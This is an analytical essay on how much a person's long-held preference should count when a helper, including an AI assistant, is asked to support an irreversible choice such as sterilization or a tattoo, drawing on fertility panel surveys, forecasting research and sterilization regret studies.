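# When past preference stability justifies helping someone make an irreversible decision

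## The question and the notions it rests on

Preference stability is how far a person's recorded preference on one matter stays the same over time. It matters in practice when someone asks for help with an irreversible decision, meaning one whose main result can't be undone, or can be undone only with great effort or expense and doubtful success. Surgeons, tattoo artists and friends have long faced such requests, and now AI assistants do too. Often the person supports the request by saying they have wanted this for years. The question is how much that history should count, both for the person deciding and for whoever is asked to help.

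Suppose a childless woman of 27, who has said since she was 17 that she wants no children, asks an AI assistant to help her find and write to a surgeon who will sterilize her. The surgeon will still make his own decision, but a good letter may affect whether he agrees to see her. Suppose also that a man who wants a tattoo of a design he first saw last week asks the same assistant to find him an artist with a free slot on Saturday.

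Most people would probably say that her ten years count for more than his one week. But the two requests also differ in what is at stake, so a helper who treats them differently may be reacting to the surgery rather than the history. To separate the two, we can keep each decision the same and change how long the person has wanted it. The woman might have settled on sterilization only last week, or the man might have carried the same drawing in his wallet since school.

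The assistant also has limited evidence of how steady her preference has been. A stability record is a helper's evidence of what a person wanted in the past, when, and why. Here the record may be one sentence, typed today, about the last ten years. Someone can want the same thing for years and leave almost no record of it, and a record can look steady because nobody asked during the months when she wavered.

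### Preference, expectation and intention

A 17-year-old might say "I don't want children", "I won't have children" or "I'm never going to have children". These similar statements can express different states of mind, some of which last longer than others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. The woman, for example, ranks a life without children above a life with them. This is a judgment of value, not a forecast. People have no ranking of options they have never compared, so at 17 she may have had no preference between sterilization and an intrauterine device (IUD), a small contraceptive that a clinician places in the womb and can remove. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, count forming a new ranking as a preference change, even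 if it replaces no earlier one.

An expectation is the future a person thinks most likely. Rackin and Bachrach (2014), in *Assessing the Predictive Value of Fertility Expectations through a Cognitive-Social Model*, stress that it carries no commitment to act. Ivanova (2025), in *Societal pessimism and trajectories of fertility expectations among Dutch non-parents*, analysed a Dutch household panel that measures expectations with the question "Do you think that you will have children in the future?" A woman who badly wants a child but has no partner might well answer no.

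An intention adds commitment to a desire. Rackin and Bachrach adopt the psychologists' account, in which someone who intends an outcome desires it, believes that a certain action will bring it about, and is to some degree committed to that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) likewise describes intention as "not merely predominant desire". The difference also appears in survey data. In *The meaning and measurement of unrealised fertility*, Broussard (2026) found that among American women aged 40 to 49 who were not sterile, 13.4% wanted a baby or another baby, while 6.6% intended to have one.

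The three respond to different things, so one can change without the others. *Fertility preferences adjusted* (Lazzari, 2025) followed 3,702 Australians who reported no fertility problem in 2015 and were interviewed again in 2019. Those who had since learned of a medical reason why they or their partner would find it hard to have a child lowered their estimate of how likely they were to have one, compared with the others and after allowing for births, new partners and money. Their desire for a child did not change significantly. This result covers four years and is little guide to what happens over twenty. *Fertility desires and expectations* (Reimondos and Gray, 2009), an earlier analysis of the same survey, linked moving in with a partner or marrying to a rise in both desire and expectation, with the larger effect on expectation.

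So it matters which of the three the woman was reporting at 17. If "I won't have children" meant that she could not imagine anyone wanting to start a family with her, a good relationship at 24 could have overturned the forecast without changing any of her preferences. If it meant that she disliked the idea of being a mother, the same relationship would have tested that dislike, and a helper could learn something from the fact that it survived.

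It is also unclear what teenagers' answers record. Rackin and Bachrach argue that people form real intentions about childbearing only when circumstances force them to, for instance when they marry. Before that, someone asked about plans for children answers from general images of families and of her own future self. They suggest that most adolescents have not yet formed real intentions. Ní Bhrolcháin and Beaujouan (2015), in *How real are reproductive goals?*, go further and propose that people largely construct their fertility preferences, expectations and intentions, so a survey answer may not report anything that existed before the question was asked.

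This should lower one's confidence in "since 17", but perhaps not by much in her case. A person can have a preference at 17 without having an intention. Both works are also mostly about people who answer an interviewer, whereas she has apparently kept raising the matter herself. Knowing the occasions on which she expressed her preference would help more than knowing the number of years. For example, a woman who ended a relationship at 23 because her partner wanted a family had to make a decision, unlike a schoolgirl filling in a questionnaire.

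### Wanting no children and wanting the operation

The woman has said for ten years that she wants no children, but she may have wanted to be sterilized for all ten years or for only two months. Her message to the assistant does not distinguish the two wishes, so it is natural to treat the long history of the first as evidence that the second is stable.

Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences, which rest on another preference together with a belief, from fundamental preferences, which rest on no other preference. In their example, you are indifferent between two lottery tickets until you learn that the left-hand one is the winner. You then want that ticket, though your wish to win has not changed. New information can therefore quickly reverse a derived preference without changing the preference it rests on.

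For most people the wish for sterilization is presumably derived from the wish for no children and beliefs about the alternatives, such as that an IUD hurts, that pills are easy to forget, or that abortion may not be available if contraception fails. A woman who learns that one of these beliefs is false might stop wanting the operation and still want no children as firmly as ever. A helper who asks only how long she has wanted to be childfree is checking the wish for no children, which was never much in doubt. To support sterilization in particular, the helper would also need evidence of why a reversible method will not do for her.

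Her answer may not depend on any fact about IUDs. Some people do not want to be able to conceive at all, and with an IUD they still could after having it removed. If she is one of them, permanence is part of what she wants, and the relevant question is how long she has wanted it.

The wish not to have children can also be derived. Ivanova lists reasons that childless adults gave in earlier interview studies, including lack of interest in children, doubts about being a good parent, and worry about passing on a genetic trait. Lack of interest looks close to fundamental. The worry about a genetic trait depends on a belief about medicine, and embryo testing might remove that worry. Two women could therefore state the same wish every year for ten years, even though completely different things would change their minds.

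### Degrees of irreversibility, and what waiting can cost

How irreversible a step is depends on how much effort it takes to undo, how likely the undoing is to work, and how much of the earlier situation it brings back. A step can be reversible in one of these respects and not in another. Laser treatment may fade a tattoo until nobody notices it, but it takes repeated sessions and can leave a mark. After a sterilization that blocks the fallopian tubes, which carry eggs towards the womb, a surgeon can try to rejoin them, but not if the tubes were removed. In vitro fertilization, in which a clinic fertilizes eggs outside the body and places an embryo in the womb, bypasses the tubes in both cases. It may give the woman a child, but it does not restore her ability to conceive without a clinic. People who agree on these facts may disagree about whether the operation is permanent because they care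 about different ones.

How irreversible a decision is also changes with time. The ability to conceive falls with age, as Lazzari notes, so a woman who regrets her sterilization at 30 has more fertility left to recover than one who regrets it at 42.

Some irreversible decisions can be tried out first. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* summarizes, thought it reasonable to approach such decisions through reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The man could wear his design as a temporary tattoo for a month to see fairly well how it would look on him. The woman could use an IUD for five years, but that is a poorer trial. She would experience those years without children while still being able to have them later, and losing that ability may be exactly what she would come to mind,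 or what she wants.

Waiting a few years keeps nearly every option open for the man, who loses only the time he would have had the tattoo. The woman can become pregnant while she waits. Giving birth is irreversible, because even if adoption passes the upbringing and the legal tie to someone else, the child exists and she has borne it. Abortion, where she can get one, ends the pregnancy but is also irreversible. The risk of pregnancy depends on her contraception in the meantime, and with a reliable method it may be small. Still, the comparison is between a small chance of an irreversible outcome she has dreaded for ten years and the near-certain, irreversible loss of an option she says she will never use.

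Waiting can also remove the option of having children, since fertility ends regardless of what anyone decides. This is mostly a risk for people who want children and put off having them. Broussard compared the number of children that American women aged 20 to 24 called ideal in 1995 with the number that women born in the same years had by 2015–2019. On that comparison, 13.5% of the group had wanted at least one child and had none. The two surveys questioned different women, and the figure cannot show that delay was the cause. Some will have changed their minds, and others never found a partner or could not conceive. For the woman of 27, the end of fertility is no loss as long as she still doesn't want children. But it limits what refusing to sterilize her can protect, because if she first comes to want a child at 48, the refusal will probably not have helped her.

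### Why a stable past might matter

Suppose the record is reliable and shows that she has wanted no children, and wanted the operation, for most of ten years. That record might bear on her request as evidence, as a matter of authority, or as a sign of authenticity. Each of these roles needs a different kind of support, so someone can accept any one and reject the others.

Past stability can be treated as evidence of future preference. She has wanted this for a long time, so she will probably go on wanting it and is less likely to feel decision regret, the later judgment or feeling that one should have chosen otherwise. This is an empirical claim, and supporting it requires showing that people with a record like hers change their minds less often than people of the same age and situation who came to the wish recently, and that the difference lasts for the fifteen or twenty years in which she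 could otherwise have had a child. If people with new wishes keep them just as often, how long she has wanted this does not help predict whether she will change her mind.

One would also have to know that she belongs in the comparison group. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives an example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of how this goes wrong. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided whether to have an epidural cannot simply assume that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is one half.

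The claim from authority is that the wishes she had at 17 and at 22 carry some weight now because they were hers, regardless of what they predict. Philosophers seldom give past preferences any weight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two exceptions are David Boonin, who holds that past preferences matter even when the person who had them is dead, and Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that a chooser should combine the values of her past, present and future selves, each with its own weight.

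The running case is a bad test of whether past preferences have authority, since the woman's past and present selves all agree. A better test is a woman who wanted no children from 17 to 26 and has wanted one since last spring. If past preferences have authority, the one she held for nine years still counts against her present wish, and defenders of this view must say how much. Relatives of a patient with dementia face a similar conflict when they have to choose between what the patient once wrote down and what the patient now seems to want. Defenders must also explain why agreement should add anything, since a request that a woman fully supports now does not obviously become stronger because she would also have supported it at 17.

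A wish is authentic if it is the person's own. A wish that has lasted ten years has persisted through changes in mood, relationships and fashion, so it may be more truly the person's own than one that appeared last week. This argument needs an account of what makes a wish a person's own, and a reason to think that lasting wishes meet that standard more often than recent ones. Duration could mislead in both directions. A strict upbringing can instill a wish that lasts for decades but may not be the person's own, and someone who undergoes a religious conversion in an afternoon can hold the new convictions as their own.

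The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the word in a narrower sense, in which someone chooses authentically only if she assigns the value of an experience herself instead of borrowing it from other people's reports. Ten years of wanting no children would not guarantee that either, if she had spent them repeating what her mother said about motherhood. People also seem to connect being true to oneself with gut feeling more than with long reflection. In a 2022 study that the encyclopedia describes, Oktar and Lombrozo gave participants stories in which careful deliberation and gut feeling favoured different choices, such as between two possible partners. Participants favoured the gut feeling where they thought authenticity was at stake. The man with the week-old design might say that his choice is of this kind, and a helper who thinks the wish is less his own will need some reason besides its age.

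## How stable preferences about children and the body are

The woman's ten years are evidence about the next fifteen only if people with such wishes tend to keep them. For wishes about children, the best way to find out is a panel survey, which puts the same question to the same people at intervals over years. Each answer is recorded at the time, so nobody has to remember at 27 what she wanted at 17. But panel questions are usually about what people expect or intend, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what they prefer.

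### A Dutch panel of people without children

Özoruç, Vermunt and colleagues (2025), in *Big Five Personality Traits and Trajectories of Fertility Expectations*, studied 5,231 Dutch people who had no children when they joined a national panel. The women were aged 18 to 44 and the men 18 to 49. Once a year between 2008 and 2022, participants could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether they thought they would have children in the future. During those years, 765 participants became parents.

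The researchers used a latent class model to reduce the huge number of different answer sequences to a few patterns. In this model, the population consists of a small number of hidden groups, called latent classes. Each class has its own curve for how likely its members are to give each answer at each age, and its own chance of a first child at each age. A computer searches for the curves and class sizes that would make the actual answers and births most probable. The researchers didn't know the number of classes in advance, so they tried one, then two, and so on, and chose mainly by a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes complexity. They settled on six classes for women and five for men, and named them after the shape of the curves.

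| Class | Share of women | Of these, became mothers | Share of men | Of these, became fathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | 40% | 92% | 44% | 84% |
| Abandoning | 15% | 65% | none found | |
| Postponement | 14% | 59% | 19% | 94% |
| Uncertain | 12% | 50% | 17% | 39% |
| Switching | 12% | 88% | 12% | 54% |
| Childfree | 7% | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The normative class expected children from 18 until at least their thirties, and most of its members had them. The childfree class is the relevant one for the woman of 27. At 18, its women were split between all three answers, but by their mid-twenties most were saying "no", and they continued to. Its men started out split between "no" and "I don't know". Özoruç and colleagues write in their discussion that this group expected to be childless from the age of 18, but their curves show that most members came to expect it during their twenties. If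 the woman was already sure at 17, she was sure earlier than was typical even in the steadiest group.

The other classes show that people's answers can be poor predictors of whether they later have children. Women in the abandoning class first expected children, became unsure at about 25 and expected none by their mid-thirties. Yet 65% became mothers, mostly when they were unsure or expected no child. Men in the switching class alternated between "no" and "I don't know" from their mid-twenties on, and more than half became fathers, at a median age of about 40. The uncertain class mostly stayed uncertain, so not knowing can also be stable.

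Women in the childfree class scored lower on average in agreeableness and extraversion than women in the normative class, but personality explained only a small part of the differences between classes. A helper therefore couldn't tell from someone's temperament whether they belonged to the childfree class.

### What the 12% means

The 12% figure for the childfree class is low partly because of how the model sorted participants, so it doesn't support telling the woman that people like her have a 12% chance of having a child. The model used all of the participants' answers and whether they had a child, so a participant's class depends partly on what she did after 27. If someone says "no" at 27 and has a baby at 34, the model may place her among the abandoning or uncertain women, because births are rare in the childfree class.

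The sorting is also uncertain. The model gives each person a probability of belonging to each class, and often no class is clearly the most likely. On a scale where 0 means the model does no better than guessing from the class sizes and 1 means it places everyone with certainty, it scored 0.47 for women and 0.50 for men. One reason is that most people gave few answers. They answered 3.6 times on average, and 1,699 of them, about a third, answered only once, which can't show whether they changed. The panel had also run for only fifteen years, so nobody was followed from 18 all the way to 44, and the curves join some people's earlier answers to other people's later ones.

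The estimates for the childfree class also rest on small numbers. The class contains about 190 women, 7% of those in the sample, and the model projects their expected births over their whole fertile life. Ivanova analysed a smaller group from the same panel, 2,359 people of whom 260 became parents, and her model found three classes of women and four of men. In the class that came early to expecting no children, she estimated that 24% of women and 28% of men became parents, against 12% and 6% in the larger study. For women, part of the difference may be that her class was nearly twice as big (13% of women) and so probably included some who were less settled. Class size explains little of the difference for men, because the two classes were similar in size (9% and 8%). With so few births, the results seem to depend a good deal on who is in the sample and how the model divides them.

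People can also become parents without coming to want a child. In the panel, stepchildren, foster children and adopted children counted as well as biological ones, and 58 of the 765 new parents were step-parents. A childfree woman could have become one by moving in with a man who had a daughter. Others may have become pregnant by accident, which is what someone who asks for sterilization is trying to prevent. Conversely, as Özoruç and colleagues point out, some people may expect to have no children because of poor health, even though they may want them badly.

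Both analyses estimate that at least seven in ten people who steadily say "no" to having children from their twenties onwards remain childless. I trust this general pattern more than the exact percentage.

### American women followed into their forties

The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, an older American survey, is a better source on whole reproductive lives. It follows people born between 1957 and 1964, whom it interviewed every year until 1994 and every two years after that. *Childless Expectations and Childlessness over the Life Course* (Rybinska and Morgan, 2019) used nineteen rounds of the survey to trace each woman's expectations and whether she had children. A quarter of the women said at least once that they expected to have no children, but only 14.8% remained childless. More than one in ten became mothers after considering childlessness.

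By those figures, at least two in five of the women who ever expected to stay childless had a child. The share is probably higher among women who expected this when young, because the quarter includes some who first said so around 40, when their childlessness was nearly settled. *From Some to None?* (Gemmill 2018) looked only at women in the same survey who never had children. It found that 56% were in a group that expected this before the age of 30, while the rest came to expect it later. So about 8% of all women expected childlessness before 30 and never had children. If most of the mothers who once considered childlessness also did so before 30, then roughly half of the young women who expected to stay childless went on to have a child. This estimate is rough, because it combines two papers that sorted the women differently, but it is far from 12%.

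Rybinska and Morgan nevertheless found that expecting to remain childless strongly predicts childlessness, whatever a woman's age when she reports it. The two results are compatible. If about half of the young women who expect no children end up without any, compared with one in seven of all women, then the expectation is a strong predictor but is still wrong about half the time.

Much of the gap between the American and Dutch figures probably comes from different definitions of expecting to have no children. Rybinska and Morgan counted anyone who gave that answer at least once in nineteen rounds. They describe indecision, in which the expectation comes and goes over the years, as one of the two main paths to childlessness. The Dutch childfree class consists of people whom the model classifies as having given the answer consistently. So a helper would want to know whether the woman of 27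 said "no" only at 17 and today, or also in the years between.

The American survey also asked teenagers how many children they wanted. In *Preferences, Partners, and Parenthood*, Nitsche and Hayford (2020) analyzed participants who were 14 to 18 when they first answered. About 17% of the girls wanted none or one. After adjusting for family background, Nitsche and Hayford estimated that 64% of these girls were mothers by 43 if they had completed a bachelor's degree, and 79% to 84% if they had less education. Among girls who had wanted two children, the estimates ranged from 83% to 95%. Wanting a very small family as a teenager therefore made a clear difference among future graduates and much less difference in most other groups.

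Nitsche and Hayford grouped girls who wanted no children with those who wanted one, because too few wanted none to analyze separately. The figures therefore don't show how many of those who wanted none changed their minds, since a girl in this group who had one child may have wanted one. A woman who wanted no children and had one also may not have changed her mind. Nitsche and Hayford cite earlier research which found that less educated American women more often had more children than they intended, largely because of mistimed or unwanted births.

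### "Not in the next three years"

A European panel appears to show much faster change. *I've changed my mind* (Albertini and Brini, 2021) used interviews with childless women aged 20 to 45 and childless men aged 20 to 50 in nine countries, including France, Italy, Georgia and Russia. Interviewers asked whether they intended to have a child during the next three years, and asked again three years later.

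At the first interview, 2,533 people said they did not intend to have a child within three years. Three years later, 238 of them had become parents. Of the 2,295 who were still childless, 962 (42%) now intended to have a child within the next three years. Among people who had intended to have a child but had not had one, 28% no longer intended to.

The question doesn't separate people who want no children from people who want them later, so this result doesn't prove that people who refuse children don't know their own minds. A 24-year-old student who has always planned to have two children after she turns 27 would say "no" at 24 and "yes" at 27. She would be one of the 962, although her plan never changed. If she had planned to start at 35, she would have said "no" both times, and Albertini and Brini would have counted her among the "voluntary childless", although she wants a family. The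 962 therefore include people whose plans never changed, and the 1,333 include people who were never refusing children.

The pattern by age fits this reading. Albertini and Brini had expected the intention to stay childless to be more stable than the intention to have a child, because going against a social norm takes some conviction. They found this only among people aged 40 or over, who have little time left to postpone having children. In the three youngest age groups, the intention to have a child was more stable. The intention to stay childless was less stable in the middle of the age range than at either end, as one would expect if many people reach the age at which they had always meant to start having children.

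The same survey also asked people whether, if they had no child in the next three years, they intended to have any at all. Albertini and Brini left this question out because intentions about the near future predict behaviour better, which was sensible for their purpose. But the woman of 27 is more usefully compared with people who answered "definitely not" to both questions, and we can infer very little about them from the 42%.

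### More people want no children

The people in these studies may also differ from people making the same request now. Psychologists Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal at Michigan State University analyzed seven rounds of a national survey with 80,000 American adults in all (reported in DeJong, 2025, *MSU study finds number of those who never want children is growing*). Among nonparents, the share who wanted no children rose from 14% in 2002 to 29% in 2023, while the share who planned to have children fell from 79% to 59%.

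Each survey round used a new sample, so the rise may come from new generations who never wanted children rather than from individuals changing their minds. Birth figures don't show whether individuals changed their minds either. The United States had 688,000 fewer births in 2024 than in 2007, even though it had 10% more women aged 20 to 39, according to the Carsey School of Public Policy's *Factors Contributing to the Demographic Cliff*. But childlessness rose most among women under 30, some of whom may still have children later.

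Wanting no children has become more common, but it is hard to say whether the wish has become more or less stable. When few people admitted to it, those who did may have been unusually determined, and a larger group could include more people who are only leaning that way. On the other hand, a woman who meets less disapproval is under less pressure to change her mind. The American women whose whole reproductive lives are on record were teenagers or in their early twenties in 1979. Women who are 27 in 2026 will turn 45 in 2044, and until about then nobody can know how many of those who said they wanted no children kept to it.

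### How well people foresee their own change

When the woman says that she will never want children, she is making a forecast about herself. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued in *The end of history illusion* that people making such forecasts underestimate how much they will change. In five studies, which they later summarized in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), they asked people either to predict how much they would change over the next ten years or to report how much they had changed over the last ten. They compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people predicted less change in their personalities, values and preferences than people ten years older remembered. People seem to recognize that they have changed a lot, but expect to change little from now on.

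The comparison has two weaknesses. The 30-year-olds and the 40-year-olds are different people, who may have lived through different things. The result also depends on memory. If 40-year-olds overestimate how much they have changed, the 30-year-olds' predictions could be accurate.

To test this, researchers have to follow the same people over time. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students rated their personality and values at the start, predicted their later ratings, rated themselves again at the end, and tried to recall their first ratings. The second group also took a test of factual knowledge. On average, the students changed 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted, a fairly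 large gap, and 0.51 more than they remembered. If people also underestimate their past change over ten years, the 2013 comparison understated the illusion.

The students were also worse at predicting declines than improvements, and hardly any of them expected to get worse. In the first group, those whose personality scores fell over the year had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but dropped by about 12. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of about 8 points and gained about 13.

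Some of the gap may be noise, however. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice, even when they haven't changed, and this kind of analysis counts any difference, up or down, as change. This mostly doesn't affect predictions, because people make them in the same sitting as the rating they start from. Molouki and colleagues checked how repeatable their two personality questionnaires were over two weeks, and the two sets of answers correlated at about 0.80 for the shorter questionnaire and 0.92 for the longer one. The longer one was also the only measure on which the general pattern did not appear. One measure in a four-month study doesn't refute the illusion, but it is a reason to suspect that the true gap is smaller than 0.72.

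In a longer test, the Midlife in the United States survey, adults rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. Harris and Busseri concluded in 2019 that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that an average can stay the same even when every individual changes, because increases and decreases cancel out. When they measured the size of each person's change regardless of direction, people had changed more than they predicted.

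Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, ran a comparable analysis and got a similar result, with an average actual change of 0.97 points against a predicted 0.82. They also found that about 36% of people had expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. The two sides largely agree on the numbers. On average, people underestimate change by about 0.15 of a point on this scale, but most individuals don't. The gap was largest among people in their forties, fifties and sixties. Those in their thirties, the youngest group in that comparison and the closest to the woman's age, had if anything predicted slightly too much change.

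In the woman's case, all this makes "never" somewhat less certain, but it gives no reason to think that she in particular will come to want a child. A woman of 27 who is sure that she wants three children is also predicting her own wishes, and having them is just as irreversible, so a helper who brings up the illusion only with people who refuse children is applying it selectively. Personality and life satisfaction are also fairly different from a wish about children. The panels test that wish more directly, because they compare what people expected with what they did.

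### Tattoos, and the operation itself

This research is less useful for the man with the week-old design. The Dutch, American and European studies of childbearing don't cover taste in tattoos or appearance. The 2013 work did cover preferences, and Molouki and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) on people's tendency to overestimate how long their present preferences will last. But Molouki and colleagues left preferences out of their own test because a change of taste is neither an improvement nor a decline. The man has some reason to think that he overestimates how long he will like the drawing, but these works don't show how many people still like a design after ten years.

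Figures on how preferences about children change can't show how long someone will want a particular tattoo. Answers about children change with age partly because the time to have them runs out, and they may change when someone finds or loses a partner. A taste for a design has no such deadline. To learn how long it lasts, researchers would have to follow people who wanted a design and never got it as well as people who did, since wearing a tattoo for years could make someone fond of it or sick of it. A man who has carried the same drawing in his wallet since school has a little evidence of how long his own taste lasts without the tattoo.

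The woman's request has a similar gap, because the panel questions were about having children and not about sterilization.

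## How many people regret sterilization, tattoos and other permanent choices

Researchers who study regret survey people who have already had the operation or the tattoo, while the panel studies record what people expect when their options are still open. Reported regret rates for sterilization range from about 2% to more than 20%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers defined regret and when they asked about it.

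### Four ways to measure regret

The most direct way to measure regret is to ask people. In the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), interviewers asked women who had been sterilized between 1978 and 1987 whether they still thought it had been "a good choice" for them. Contraceptive Technology Update's *Young age a factor in sterilization regret* (1999) explains that a "no" counted as regret. A yes-or-no answer is easy to interpret, but it doesn't separate mild second thoughts from years of distress.

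Researchers can also use the Decision Regret Scale to measure how strong the regret is. OHRI's *Decision Regret Scale*, a page by the Ottawa institute that distributes the scale, says it measures "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision. People rate five statements, such as "I regret the choice that was made", from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and researchers convert the answers to a score from 0 to 100. Someone who always picks the most favourable answer scores 0, while someone who always picks the second most favourable, and so merely agrees that her decision was right, scores 25.

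The rate therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey of 1,373 people, 84% scored above 0 and 50% scored above 25. The rate can also differ between the scale and a single question. Among about 110 spinal surgery patients in *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction*, 59% showed some regret on the scale, but 37% did when asked one direct question.

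The scale partly measures disappointment too, since one of its statements is that the choice did harm. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on cancer patients, links regret to a sense of responsibility or self-blame, which disappointment lacks. A patient with a bad complication may agree that surgery harmed her and still think she was right to have it.

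A third measure is whether people want the operation reversed. A woman sterilized at 28, when she had two children and an unhappy marriage, might want another child with a new husband at 36. She would tell an interviewer she wants a reversal, but she may still think she chose correctly at 28. Conversely, a man with lasting pain after a vasectomy may regret it but not want a child.

Finally, researchers can count what people do, such as having reversal surgery or fertility treatment. This avoids arguments over wording but misses people who regret their choice and can't afford treatment or have been told it won't work. It can also include people who have no regret. Galano, Tillou and colleagues (2026) studied 274 French vasectomy patients in *A few minutes of surgery for a lifetime of regret?*. One man had a reversal because he wanted another child, and planned a second vasectomy afterwards.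 The researchers did not count him among those with regret.

### Two American sources on sterilization

CREST followed 11,232 women aged 18 to 44 for up to 14 years. *Poststerilization regret* (1999) reports how many ever expressed regret, and *Requesting information about and obtaining reversal after tubal sterilization* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2000) reports how many asked about a reversal or had one. The other main source is the National Survey of Family Growth, a government survey with a new sample of Americans in each round. *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age* (Danvers and Evans, 2022) uses data on 1,549 sterilized women from the 2015–2019 rounds. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period.

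| Women | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, 30 or younger at surgery | Ever said it was not a good choice, within 14 years | 20.3% |
| CREST, over 30 at surgery | The same | 5.9% |
| CREST, all ages | Asked for information about reversal, within 14 years | 14.3% |
| CREST, all ages | Had a reversal, within 14 years | 1.1% |
| National survey 2015–2019, 21 to 30 at surgery | Had a reversal or definitely wanted one | 12.6% |
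| National survey 2015–2019, over 30 at surgery | The same | 6.7% |
| National survey 2022–2023, all ages | Definitely wanted a reversal | 13.5% |
| National survey 2022–2023, all ages | Definitely or probably wanted a reversal | 21.3% |

The CREST figures are cumulative probabilities. For each period between interviews, the researchers estimated how likely a woman with no regret so far was to express it for the first time, then combined these estimates into one figure for all 14 years. A woman who expressed regret in her third year but at no later interview still counts. The cumulative figure therefore cannot fall over time, whereas the national survey records what each woman wants on the day of the interview.

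This probably explains an apparent conflict between the national survey and CREST. *Age and Risk of Sterilization Regret* (2022), a commentary on Danvers and Evans, notes that regret in the national survey rose until about age 35 and then fell steadily until 45, whereas in CREST it increased over time. Both could be true of the same women if many have a period of regret in their thirties that later passes. Another possible explanation for the national pattern, though a less comforting one, is that women stop wanting a reversal because they are getting too old to have a child.

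In CREST, younger women were more than three times as likely as older women to regret sterilization. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, the ratio fell to 1.9, so much of the gap is associated with factors other than age. One is how recently a woman had given birth. Among women aged 30 or younger, 22.3% of those sterilized within a year of their youngest child's birth regretted it, compared with 16.2% when the child was two or three, 11.3% at four to seven, and 8.3% at eight or more. The familiar "one in five" figure therefore largely describes young mothers. The most common reason younger women gave for regret was a change in the number of children they wanted. Herbert Peterson, one of the researchers, told Contraceptive Technology Update that young women are also more likely to divorce and remarry while they can still have children.

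The national survey's totals are uncertain because some answers are missing. In 2022–2023, about 18% of sterilized women gave no usable answer about reversal, partly because Chiang and colleagues treated "don't know" as missing. If none of these women wanted a reversal, the 21.3% would drop to about 18%, and if all of them did, it would rise to about 35%, though neither extreme is likely. Missing answers may also help explain why two analyses of the same two survey rounds differ. Chiang and colleagues found that 16.6% of women in one round and 11.2% in the other definitely wanted a reversal, while Danvers and Evans reported 10.2% across both rounds.

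The share who definitely or probably wanted a reversal was higher in 2006–2010, at 26.8%. Women may have become more content with their decisions, but Chiang and colleagues suggest other explanations for the drop. More surgeons now remove the tubes, and a woman who knows hers are gone may not say she wants them rejoined. In vitro fertilization (IVF) has also improved, so fewer women may see reversal surgery as the way to have a child.

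### Childless women

The woman of 27 has no children, and the two American sources seem to contradict each other on childless women. Among women of 30 or younger in CREST, those who had never given birth were the least likely to regret the operation, at 6.3%. In the national survey from 2006 to 2019, childless women were the most likely to want a reversal, with odds about seven to nine times those of mothers before adjustment for other characteristics. At those odds, if a quarter of mothers wanted a reversal, roughly seven in ten childless women would too.

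The number of childless women surveyed is a more likely explanation for the gap between 6% and 70% than differences in wording, which can hardly account for a gap that large. Childless women made up 0.87% of the 3,344 sterilized women in the pooled survey, or about thirty people if we ignore the survey's weighting. In the newest round, 2022–2023, they were 0.26% of 391, or about one person, which is too few to settle the matter. CREST's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 9.4%, which is narrow enough to require at least a couple of hundred women. Danvers and Evans found no significant link between number of children and a definite wish for reversal, but they too must have had very few childless women in their data.

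Chiang and colleagues also don't report why those thirty or so childless women had surgery. The survey counts a woman as sterilized if she says she has ever had both tubes "tied, cut, or removed". Some of the childless women may have wanted children but had both tubes removed because of an infection, though this is only a guess. Such women would naturally want their fertility back. Just ten of them would greatly change the result for childless women, but would not visibly affect a group as large as the several thousand mothers. In CREST the problem should be small, since more than 95% of the women chose sterilization as contraception and not for their health.

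CREST has a different weakness. Surgeons in the late 1970s and 1980s were often reluctant to sterilize young women without children, so those who got the operation may have been unusually determined. If surgeons now agree more readily, the rate of regret among such women could be higher. Childless women in CREST were apparently less likely to call sterilization a bad choice, but Schmidt and colleagues found that the number of living children made no difference to whether women asked for information about reversal. Among women sterilized between 18 and 24, 40.4% asked.

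Even so, 6.3% is the most relevant figure available for the 27-year-old woman, because it comes from women of about her age who had no children and mostly chose the operation as contraception. Many of them made that choice over four decades ago, so a true rate of 10% today would not be surprising, though 70% would be.

### Who made the decision

Regret also varies with how people came to be sterilized. In a 2021 survey, published in 2024, Canadian researchers questioned 844 sterilized people recruited through social media. According to a summary by the gynaecologist Rebecca Allen, 15.9% agreed or strongly agreed that they regretted the choice. The average score on the Decision Regret Scale was 19.3. Someone who agrees, but not strongly, that she chose well would score 25, and higher scores mean more regret. Scores were higher among people who said their partner or doctor had mainly made the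 decision, who had the operation soon after a birth, or who had since started a new relationship.

People who regret a sterilization may well be more likely to answer an advertisement about sterilization regret, so the 15.9% is a weak estimate for Canadians in general. Only 10.4% of participants said they would like children or more children, so even if all of them regretted the operation, about a third of the people with regret had some other reason for regretting it.

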